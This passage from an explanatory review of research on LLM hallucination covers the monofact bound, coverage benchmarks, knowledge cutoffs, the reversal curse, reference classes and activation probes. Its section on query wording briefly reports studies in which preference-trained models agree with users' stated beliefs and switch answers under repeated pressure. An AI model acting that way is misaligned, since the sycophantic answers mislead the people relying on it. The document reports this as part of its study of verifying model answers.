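Calibration here concerns whole pieces of information. If a model generates each of a group of statements with probability 0.001, those statements should on average have probability 0.001 in the kind of text it trained on. A model that only repeated its training statements would never hallucinate, but its miscalibration would be about 0.18. Kalai and Vempala therefore don't claim that hallucination is inevitable. Post-training can reduce it while making calibration worse, and OpenAI's plots show that GPT-4's calibration got worse after reinforcement learning. The bound may be too weak to matter for a post-trained chatbot.

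The facts also have to be arbitrary, meaning that nobody could work them out from the rest of the corpus. A person's lunch order is arbitrary, unless they eat the same thing every day, but the answer to a sum is not. In the simplest version of the bound, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and the training statements are independent and all true. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that without the further assumption that unseen statements have equal expected probability, the error term grows with the size of the corpus, and the bound becomes vacuous for a large enough corpus.

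Finally, the 17% is a share of all the statements the model would generate without a prompt, whereas a chatbot user asks about something in particular. Kalai and Vempala suggest that unfamiliar prompts could make hallucination more likely, but their formula doesn't give an error rate for a specific question.

The bound applies separately to different types of fact, including citations. Most papers appear in several indexes, on their authors' web pages and in other papers' reference lists, so few would be monofacts. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to make models invent references, and that the cause may be something else, such as limited capacity. The repetition of references also counts against Kelly's premise that the details of particular citations don't recur.

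### Experiments with the monofact rate

It is hard to list every fact in a web-sized corpus, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built small corpora in which they controlled the monofact rate. Their first models predicted each item in a list from the item before it. Each model trained on 10,000 statements, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate didn't reach 100% because miscalibration also rose.

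Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies, with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models again made fewer false statements when the rate was lower. These models are tiny by current standards, and the biographies follow fixed templates, so the experiments support the direction of the effect but can't be used to estimate a chatbot's error rate.

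A high monofact rate can also be useful. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that a discovery is also an unseen statement that happens to be true. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of a materials database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. A monofact here was a combination of elements that occurred once in the training set. This is broader than a single fact because the same elements can form different compounds, as hydrogen and oxygen form both water and hydrogen peroxide.

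Models trained on more monofacts recovered more of the new materials, and the same happened in a second task, where the models proposed edits to DNA sequences. To check whether variety explained the result, the researchers built sets of 10,000 examples that covered the same 5,000 combinations of elements but had different monofact rates. Discoveries still increased with the rate. When they trained a model on the same examples three or five times, its calibration got worse and the relation between monofact rate and discoveries disappeared.

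When the test materials came from the same database version as the training examples, a higher monofact rate produced both more discoveries and more hallucinations. Uzunoglu and colleagues explain this by dropping the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, because chemistry makes some candidates more plausible than others. If each plausible candidate has a probability between α and β of being true, the ratio of expected discoveries to expected hallucinations among them lies between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β). With a probability of 0.5, there is one expected hallucination per expected discovery, and with 0.1 there are nine.

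The monofact rate estimates how much a corpus leaves out. A model's statements about the missing part are more likely to be true the more the rest of the corpus constrains them. A new crystal proposed by a model may therefore be worth testing in the laboratory, but a model's guess at what someone ordered for lunch is almost certainly wrong if the order isn't in the corpus.

### Counting phrases to detect errors

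A reader can't use any of this to tell whether a particular answer is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tried to detect wrong answers by counting how often phrases appear in the training data. They used two RedPajama-INCITE models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, because the models' training corpus is public, and they indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of it with a suffix array. The models answered factual questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open without any supporting text, and questions from CoQA about a passage they were given.

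For each question, Zhang and colleagues counted every sequence of one to five tokens in the corpus and averaged the counts. They did the same for sequences of one and two tokens in the answer, and also counted the whole answer and key phrases from the question. A second score measured how often a sequence continues in the way it does in the question or answer:

log [count of n tokens / count of the first n − 1 tokens]

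If "for the Communist" occurred 1,000 times and "for the Communist Manifesto" 400 times, the ratio would be 0.4 (taking each word as one token). The score for a whole question or answer is the average of the logarithms of these ratios.

A score's AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the frequency of the question's wording had an AUROC of only about 0.6. On CoQA it had no measurable relation to correctness, presumably because the passage supplied what the model needed. The frequency of the answer did help predict correctness on CoQA, though less under a looser marking scheme. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted correctness better than any of the frequency counts.

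Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers to separate right answers from wrong ones, using sets with equal numbers of each. A decision tree of depth 3 asks up to three yes-or-no questions in a row about the scores, and a tree of depth 7 asks up to seven. These are the accuracies on test questions for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, single threshold | 0.762 | 0.642 | 0.697 |
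| Log-probability, depth-3 tree | 0.773 | 0.588 | 0.712 |
| Counts added, depth-3 tree | 0.781 | 0.727 | 0.728 |
| Log-probability, depth-7 tree | 0.758 | 0.552 | 0.701 |
| Counts added, depth-7 tree | 0.778 | 0.733 | 0.705 |

The depth-7 tree is a poor baseline for the gain from 0.552 to 0.733 on NQ-Open. Using log-probability alone, it scored 0.806 on its training questions, so it had mostly learned their peculiarities. A single threshold did better on the test questions, at 0.642, which halves the gain. That figure also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.126. On TriviaQA and CoQA the gains were at most two percentage points, and the trends for the smaller model were similar.

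Even these gains may not come entirely from the counts. The larger set of scores also included the log-probability of the question, which measures how typical its wording is for the model. A one-line rule could also catch some of the errors without any corpus, because the model sometimes repeated "Q:", the label that marks a question in its prompt, instead of answering. One tree that used the continuation scores isolated a group of 57 wrong outputs, and all the examples that Zhang and colleagues print from this group are of that kind.

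The counts probably still carry some signal. Under the looser marking scheme, log-probability was nearly useless on NQ-Open, at 0.509 for the depth-7 tree, and the larger set of scores raised this to 0.636. But Zhang and colleagues compared the counts only with log-probability, so their results don't show whether a reader with time for 100 checks would find more errors with counts than with semantic entropy.

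A phrase's absence from the corpus is also not strong evidence of anything. In the NQ-Open questions, 21% of the four-token sequences and 44% of the five-token sequences do not appear anywhere in its 1.3 trillion tokens. Some of these are ordinary English, such as "asked king to send him".

### Common and rare tasks

People can ask about a familiar fact in an unfamiliar way. Answering "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the third letter of the capital of France?" both depend on knowing that the capital is Paris, but the first is a common task and the second is rare.

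McCoy, Yao and colleagues studied this kind of difference in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They asked models to decode shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "cat" into "png", and a shift of 2 turns it into "ecv". Both shifts are equally simple, but people on the internet have long used a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and the answers to jokes, and GPT-4 was much better at decoding that shift than a shift of 2.

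GPT-4 also decoded messages more accurately when the answer was a probable sequence of words (51% correct) than when it was an improbable one (13%). The decoding procedure is the same for both, so a system that simply followed it would not show this difference. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to training on next-word prediction.

Writing out intermediate steps helps but doesn't remove the effect. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode text step by step, and its accuracy still ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was. In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did far better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each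 word. But it was still more accurate on common tasks and probable answers, and used fewer reasoning tokens for them.

Current models probably solve most of these puzzles, so the old percentages shouldn't be applied to them. The finding matters for verification because it gives checkers a reason to count how often a task appears in the corpus, as well as how often its subject does. Millions of mentions of Paris, for example, don't show how often the corpus includes questions about the third letter of a city's name. Tasks are also harder to count than phrases because people can ask for the same thing in many ways.

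How often a word appears in the training data also affects how well a model knows it. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) reports that models trained on 10 to 100 million words do sharply worse on rare words than on common ones.

### Where frequency misleads

Many people believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Plenty of documents mention both the Wall and the Moon, but some repeat the claim and others correct it. A high count of such documents suggests that the subject appeared often in a model's training data, but it doesn't show which version the model will give. The Kalai–Vempala bound doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods. Popular facts can also displace rarer ones in a model's answers. Li cites work by another group in which hallucination increased with the popularity of competing knowledge, so a model could answer a question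 about an obscure person wrongly because a famous person has a similar name.

If 500 websites copy the same biography of the minor poet, a model will probably learn its contents well, but the 500 pages are still only one source. If the biography gives the wrong birthplace, the model may too. Copying can also make the Good–Turing estimate too low. If a crawler collected each of the 1,000 statements twice, the corpus would contain 2,000 statements and no monofacts, so the estimate would fall from 18% to zero, although new statements would give unseen facts as often as before.

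Repetition in training doesn't have a consistent effect on hallucination. When Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the biographies ten times late in the fine-tuning of T5-small, its hallucination rate fell by about 40%. In both GPT-2 models, late repetition raised the hallucination rate, and only early repetition lowered it, by 8% to 10%. T5-small's error rate on prompts that asked for a specific fact stayed about the same. It seems to have hallucinated less because it wrote more often about the repeated facts, which doesn't help a person who asks about other facts.

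A low count can mislead too. Chemists name elements that nobody has made yet by giving each digit of the atomic number its own syllable and adding "ium". The syllables for 1, 4 and 6 are "un", "quad" and "hex", so element 146 is unquadhexium. That name may be very rare in a corpus, but a model that has learned the rule can produce it, and a reader can check it in seconds. Li left such questions out of the test because they measure reasoning rather than memory. A checker has to ask whether a fact follows from something common before treating a low count as a warning. Even then, the cipher experiments suggest that a model may apply a familiar rule less reliably when the result is an improbable string.

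A wrong answer can consist entirely of phrases that are common in the training corpus. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia. "Sydney" is a common word, and many documents mention Sydney and Australia together, very likely more than mention Canberra and Australia. Any count a checker made from the question and answer would be high, wrongly suggesting that the answer is reliable. Comparing Sydney's count with Canberra's wouldn't expose the error either, and the checker would need to know the right answer already to choose Canberra for the comparison.

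## How well a model covers a subject area

Domain coverage is how well a trained model represents a subject area and answers questions across it. A checker can measure part of it without counting anything in the corpus. For example, if she suspects that a model mistakes large cities for capitals, she can ask it for the capitals of Australia, Turkey, Brazil and fifty other countries, check the answers, and calculate how often it was wrong.

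A subject can take up a lot of the corpus and still have poor coverage. A corpus with 10,000 copies of one drug's leaflet has plenty of text on pharmacology, but a model can learn about only one drug from those copies. Calderon and colleagues found that models also fail to recall facts they have encoded. Conversely, a model that has learned the rule for naming undiscovered elements can name ones that hardly any document mentions. Post-training also changes coverage. A model trained to decline medical questions answers fewer of them, although the corpus is the same.

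No model can cover everything, and Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) give a counting argument for this in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. At most about 2^c different models fit in c bits, but n unrelated yes-or-no facts could have 2^n different sets of answers. Once n is well above c, most of these sets don't match any model of that size. The argument doesn't identify which facts a particular model gets wrong, so researchers have to question the model to find them.

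### Measuring coverage with questions

The tester first defines the area, because "law" and "English contract law" can give very different results. The tester then draws questions from the area without regard to what the model is good at, asks them with web search turned off, and marks each response against an answer key. If the model declines to answer, the tester records this separately from an error.

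Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, did this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and business. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. If c answers are correct, p partially correct and i incorrect, and the model declines a questions, then

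accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, 5 partially and 15 incorrectly, and declines 20. Its accuracy is 60%, its hallucination rate is 15/40, or 37.5%, and its index is 45. A reader who already has an answer from the model needs to know instead what share of its answers are wrong, which is 15/80, or about 19%.

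A low hallucination rate doesn't imply good coverage, because a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page, at 1%. It is a very small model that probably declined nearly everything it couldn't answer.

### Results by subject

When Jackson and colleagues published the benchmark in November 2025, only three of 36 models gave more correct than incorrect answers. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, and no model's accuracy was above 39%. Models have since improved a great deal. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon has an index of 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46.

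Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Together with its index of 46, this implies that it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly, so between a fifth and a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and index of 54 imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, so at most about 7% of the answers it gave were wrong. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but a reader had more reason to doubt any given answer from it.

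These error rates don't apply to everyday questions. Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write questions that only an expert should be able to answer, and tested them on models from several companies to make sure they were hard enough. A model that gets a quarter of these questions wrong could do much better on the legal questions people usually ask.

In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 was best in business, and Grok 4 was best in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A user who picks a model by its overall score may therefore get a weaker one for her subject.

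Rankings don't show how much to trust the top model, though. Artificial Analysis colours its results for each domain on a scale from the worst model to the best. A model with a green square for law did better than the others, but all of them may still make many errors. The colours also don't show whether a model is more reliable in law than in health.

All the questions are in English, and many of their sources come from the US, the UK and other English-speaking countries. A high score in law is therefore weak evidence that a model knows Polish tenancy law. A model may also answer a question correctly in one language and wrongly in another, so a checker would need test questions in the language the model will be asked in, whether that is Polish or a language with much less text online, such as Amharic.

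### Invented concepts in place of rare ones

Testing a model on rare facts is hard because someone has to find the right answers first. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) avoids this problem with questions about things that don't exist. If a model describes an invented disease, the tester knows the description is wrong without needing an answer key.

Jung and Gonen made most of their invented terms by replacing words in real ones. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". They named events, places and works by joining a common pattern, such as "Methods in", to a rarer phrase, as in the conference name "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded any result that appeared in a corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, which left 62,411 concepts. Nearly half of these came from a single medical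 dataset.

Researchers asked models whether each invented concept exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. A second model judged whether each response declined to answer, and any that didn't counted as a hallucination. Six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters hallucinated on 16.2% of the questions about whether a concept exists and 33.4% of the questions about its meaning. The average rate per model ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. In a smaller test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, still gave meanings for 35% of the invented concepts.

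Jung and Gonen tested whether invented concepts can stand in for rare ones, meaning real concepts that occur at most 15 times in the corpus. They recorded how often eight models declined four types of question about terms and about named entities, which gave 64 pairs of rates. The rates for invented and rare concepts had a correlation of 0.755, compared with 0.322 for invented and common concepts, which occur at least 500 times. This suggests that the first correlation isn't just a result of some models being more cautious about everything, since that should have made the second correlation high too.

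PhantomBench measures whether a model declines to answer when it lacks knowledge, because any description of an invented disease is wrong. It doesn't measure how many rare facts the model knows, since a description of a real but rare disease may be correct. The models with the lowest hallucination rates also tended to decline more questions about real concepts, so they achieved some of their success by giving fewer useful answers.

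Some of the invented terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis", have a sensible meaning. Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a model could work out what the phrase would mean, but its explanation would count as a hallucination. The scoring can also miss hallucinations. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which a model had declined to answer and found false or invented information in 17% of them.

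### Models trained for medicine and law

If more text on a subject always improved coverage, models with extra training in medicine or law should be better at recognising invented terms from their own field. Jung and Gonen compared three of these models with the general models they were based on or closest to:

| Field | General model | Hallucination rate | Specialist model | Hallucination rate |
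|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B | 90% | MedGemma 4B | 47% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B | 67% | BioMistral 7B | 76% |
| Law | Mistral 7B | 64% | SaulLM 7B | 90% |

Only MedGemma did better than its general counterpart. BioMistral and SaulLM may cover real medicine and law better than Mistral, which this test can't show, but they were more likely to explain terms that don't exist. These are small models, and current specialist systems may behave differently, but a model's being labelled a specialist isn't enough to establish how well it covers the subject.

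### How recent the knowledge is

A model can cover a subject well but miss recent changes to it. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers required intervention. The model applied less protective US standards and didn't mention a limit that the EU had set at that level in February 2024. It also gave no sign that its information might be out of date.

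Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has no training data. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff" separately. Both are June 2026 for this model, which came out on 1 September. The two dates can differ because the training data may include too few documents from the last months before the cutoff to cover them well.

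In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that best matches the model. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and is lowest for text the model predicts best. The RedPajama model's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from 2019.

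Cheng and colleagues found two causes in the training corpora. New collections of web pages contain many old pages, including old copies of Wikipedia articles. Developers remove duplicates, but their software often misses copies that differ by a few edits. A model may therefore train on several outdated versions of an article and only one current version.

This method requires the model's token probabilities, which many companies don't release. Pęzik and colleagues instead asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as when the actor Adan Canto died. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. An algorithm then searched for dates that split the scores into periods with different averages. It applied a penalty for each extra split to avoid splitting at every small change.

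| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff stated by the model | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

A model's own statement of its training cutoff is a poor guide, since gpt-oss-120b gave a date nearly three years before the one its developer stated. The model's measured knowledge of events dropped ten months before the developer's date. It declined only 32% of questions about events after the drop and tried to answer the rest, though it mostly didn't know those events.

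Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop may mark the end of an early stage of training, with less new text added later. But 11 of their 35 models, from nine developers, have a drop dated 19 or 26 February 2023, and so many developers are unlikely to have ended a stage of training in the same week. The questions may have become harder then, or the models may have shared a source that had less text from that point on. The final drops are better evidence about the training data, because they vary between models and are often close to the stated cutoff.

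*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a model's knowledge can also extend up to a few months past its stated cutoff, and recommends the release date as a safer upper limit. A checker can therefore rule out the model's parameters as the source of a claim about an event after release. Coverage of events in the last year before the cutoff is likely to be thin.

Web search helps only if the system uses it. A question about lead levels doesn't mention a date, so a model may answer it from what it learned in training without checking whether the rules have changed.

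### Which questions count as similar

To apply a coverage score to a single answer, a checker has to choose a reference class, the group of test questions she considers similar to her own.

Suppose a test of a model's knowledge of poets has 80 questions about famous poets and 20 about obscure ones. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The model answers 95% of the first group correctly and 50% of the second:

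| Questions | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous poets | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Obscure poets | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 86 | 86% |

A reader who asked about Dante should expect an error rate of 5%, and one who asked about the minor poet from Siena should expect 50%, so the overall rate of 14% is a poor estimate for both. The overall rate also depends on the tester's choice of questions. With 20 questions about famous poets and 80 about obscure ones, the same model would have had an error rate of 41%.

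Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism. Every belief comes from a process that belongs to many types at once, and each type has its own success rate. The model's answer about the minor poet is an answer from this model, an answer about a birthplace, an answer about an obscure person, and an answer requested on a Tuesday. The narrowest type contains only this answer, so its success rate is either 0% or 100%, which just restates whether the answer is true. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that reliabilists have no principled way to pick the type that matters.

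The same gap appears when philosophers apply reliabilism to AI. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) equates the chance of forming a true belief from a model's output with the model's accuracy "over the relevant set of situations". *Beyond transparency* (2025) argues for defining reliability as a tendency to give correct results, rather than as just a track record. But this definition still depends on "an appropriate range of cases", which someone has to choose.

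### Narrower classes and weighted averages

A checker can choose classes by what is known to cause errors. The deletion experiment by Kandpal and colleagues gives a reason to separate common facts from rare ones, whereas there is no known reason to think the day of the week matters. *Beyond transparency* similarly allows methods, subject knowledge and past results to count as evidence of reliability.

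This excludes many useless classes, but an answer may still depend on how common or recent the fact is, the language, the type of task and the wording of the question. If the checker splits each of these five factors into two groups, she gets 32 classes. AA-Omniscience has an average of 143 questions per topic, which would leave four or five per class.

Accuracy scores for a subject are very uncertain when they come from few questions. If a model answers 10 of 20 questions about obscure poets correctly, its true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If it answered half of 143 questions correctly, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way. Artificial Analysis has released a tenth of its questions to the public, or about 14 per topic, which would give a margin of about 26 points. Jackson and colleagues warn against using this public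 set to judge single domains. High reliability is even harder to establish, since a model must answer about 300 questions in a row without an error for us to be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%.

Instead of discarding the less similar questions, a checker could give them less weight:

estimated error rate = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where eᵢ is 1 if the model got test question i wrong and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the similarity of that question to hers. Suppose she asks about the minor poet, and gives each question about an obscure poet a weight of 1 and each question about a famous poet a weight of 0.1. The four errors on famous poets and ten on obscure poets then give

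(0.1 × 4 + 1 × 10) / (0.1 × 80 + 1 × 20) = 10.4/28

or about 37%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 38 equally weighted questions, rather than 20. But it's also too low, because the famous poets pull it down from 50%. With a weight of zero she would be back to 20 questions, and with a weight of 1 she would be back to the misleading 14%.

The weights are therefore another way of choosing a reference class. Software could set them by comparing the questions as vectors, but "Where was Dante born?" and the same question about the minor poet have nearly the same wording and very different error rates. A checker can test any set of weights by holding back some questions with known answers and seeing whether the weighted rates predict the model's errors on them. This gives the checker a reason to prefer one set to another, but it doesn't solve the reference class problem, since two sets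 could predict equally well overall and disagree about the minor poet.

Writing more test questions would reduce the uncertainty, but this is hardest for the subjects where coverage is likely to be worst. Each question needs a reliable source for its answer, and such sources are harder to find for obscure poets than for Dante.

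## How the wording of a query changes the answer

Two questions about the same fact can have very different error rates. A model may correctly answer "the Boardwalk club" when asked where Oasis played their first gig, but fail when asked which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. Calderon and colleagues use this example to show why one wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the fact.

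Query structure is the set of features of a question that can change the answer while the fact asked about stays the same. It includes the question's wording, direction, names and assumptions. These features are much easier to study than a training corpus because anyone who can use a chatbot can reword a question and compare the answers.

### Asking the question in reverse

In 2023 Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't supply A when given B. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) repeats their best-known example, "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer". In Berglund and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time.

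This happens because pretraining on the sentence about Tom Cruise makes his mother's name more probable after his, but not the reverse. His name comes first in the sentence, so the model never has to predict it from hers.

Researchers disagree about whether more balanced training text would help. *Comprehension Without Competence* argues that a model trained equally on both orders would still learn two separate rules. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which models trained on both orders were almost equally accurate in both directions. It attributes the failures to word order and reports no sign that the models misunderstood inverse relations such as "mother of" and "child of".

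Both positions could be partly right. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that models answered reversed questions only if training had required them to predict the entity that normally comes first. Even then, the activations looked as though the model had stored the two directions as separate entries. Training on both orders can therefore correct the answers without giving the model one fact it can use in either direction. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the mix of training examples for a one-billion-parameter model raised its success on reversed questions from near zero to 50%.

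The more recent models that Calderon and colleagues tested still did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. But when the questions came with four possible answers, the models picked the right answer as often for reversed questions as for direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the fact but fail to recall it. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) reports a similar suggestion from 2024.

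Another possible explanation for the multiple-choice result is that when "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can recall the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned. Choosing correctly then doesn't show that it has stored a link from the club to the band.

A reader can use this difference to check an answer. If the model names Oasis, she can start a new conversation and ask where Oasis played their first gig. If the model then names the Boardwalk, the two answers are consistent. Letting the model reason before it answers also helps, and Calderon and colleagues found that the gains were largest for rare facts and reversed questions.

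*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a fact doesn't always give a valid question. Dante was born in Florence, but "Who was born in Florence?" has many correct answers, so a model that gives one other than Dante hasn't made a mistake.

### Facts a model has stored but does not produce

Rewording a question can also change the answer, even when the question's direction stays the same. Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that language models of the time often gave inconsistent answers to paraphrases. Calderon and colleagues asked each question in a form close to the Wikipedia text and again in a more natural form. They conclude that models recall a fact less well the more a question's wording differs from the patterns in which they learned it.

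Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tried to measure how much a model has stored but doesn't express. They start with a list of right and wrong answers to a question and a method of scoring them. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that method, is

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

Suppose a model is asked who wrote *Frankenstein*, with "Mary Shelley" and "Mary W. Shelley" as right answers and Bram Stoker, Lord Byron and Jane Austen as wrong ones. Matching each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. If "Mary Shelley" scores above all three wrong answers but "Mary W. Shelley" scores above only Austen, the right answer scores higher in four of the six pairs, so K is 4/6, or 0.67.

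Gekhman and colleagues call K external knowledge when they calculate it with scores based on the model's token probabilities, and internal knowledge when the scores come from a linear classifier trained on the model's activations. If internal knowledge is higher, they call the difference hidden knowledge. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question.

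Internal knowledge was 40% higher on average, equivalent to a K of 0.70 rather than 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the list, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer for 9% of the questions, although the model had not produced it in any of the 1,000 samples.

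Some of the classifier's success may come from its training on about 2,000 other questions about the same four kinds of fact, which could have taught it general signs of a plausible author or record label. Gekhman and colleagues' proposed definition also averages K over all paraphrases of a question, but they used only the original wording to save computation. An answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts at one wording might appear quickly with another.

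### Premises and leading context

The question "Why did Einstein refuse the Nobel Prize?" assumes that he refused it. A model that continues the text in the most probable way may give a reason, because explanations usually follow "why" questions.

Jung and Gonen asked six models about invented terms such as "entermolecule chemistry". The models hallucinated about twice as often when asked what a term meant, which takes its existence for granted, as when asked whether it existed. The presupposition may not explain the whole difference, because a model can answer "no" to a question about existence but has to reject a question about meaning. Still, a reader would do well to ask whether something happened before asking why it did.

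Text that comes before the question can have a similar effect. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, asked 16 open models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither. They then asked again after inserting 100 statements about things that don't exist. One version used unfamiliar inventions, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and another used well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, the city in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*.

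When the unfamiliar inventions were added, models stopped calling up to 36.3% of the true statements true. This figure counts changes to "neither" as well as to "false". Well-known fiction had a much smaller effect, so the length of the added text can't be the whole cause.

A user's own opinions can also lead the model. Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, cites studies in which models trained on human preferences tended to agree with beliefs the user had stated. In longer conversations, models often held their position at first, gave way under repeated pressure, and sometimes changed back. If a reader replies, "Are you sure? I thought it was Pisa," and the model switches to Pisa, the switch is evidence of how the model responds to pressure but little evidence of where the poet was born. Asking again in a new conversation is a cleaner test.

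### What a region of representational space is

Kelly proposes examining the query because, Kelly says, its structure determines which regions of the representational space the model passes through. Part of this is literally true, since each activation vector is a point in that space. A region is a set of such points, such as those within a certain distance of a given point or on one side of a boundary. The vectors change from layer to layer as the model processes a question, and researchers describe these changes as a path.

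Different wordings contain different tokens, so they nearly always produce different paths through the model's activation space. A difference in paths alone doesn't explain why one wording gets a wrong answer. To explain that, researchers have to find regions of the space associated with particular kinds of answer, and show that moving the activations from one region to another changes the output.

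*Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* reports that the paths cluster near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and that an equation with few parameters describes them well. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tracked the activations of eight models from sentence to sentence as they reasoned, and fitted a statistical model with four "regimes", or typical patterns of movement. The description used 40 dimensions, which captured about half of the activations' variance, so the four regimes are a simplified picture of written reasoning. Nobody has shown that two wordings of a factual question fall into different regimes.

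### How probes work

A probe tests whether a particular piece of information can be read from the activations. To build one for truth, researchers run a model on many statements they know to be true or false and record the activation vector h at one layer. They then fit a list of weights w and a number b so that

w · h + b

is above zero for the true statements and below zero for the false ones. If h is (2, −1), w is (0.5, 1) and b is 0.2, the result is 1 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.2, and the probe classifies the statement as true. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same. The researchers then test the probe on new statements, preferably about other subjects.

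A successful probe shows that a simple calculation can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers shift h in the direction of w while the model is running and see whether its answers change.

Dies and colleagues also used probes to test how stable the boundary around true statements is. They relabelled the unfamiliar inventions as true and retrained the probe on the same activations. The new probe rejected up to 32.7% of the true statements that the old one had accepted. This shows that activations for unfamiliar inventions lie close enough to those for true statements to move the boundary a long way. It isn't evidence that the model changed its verdict, because nothing in the model had changed. The inventions that most affected the model's answers also moved the boundary most, which makes the probe results more useful than they would be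 alone.

### Answers that researchers can decode but the model does not give

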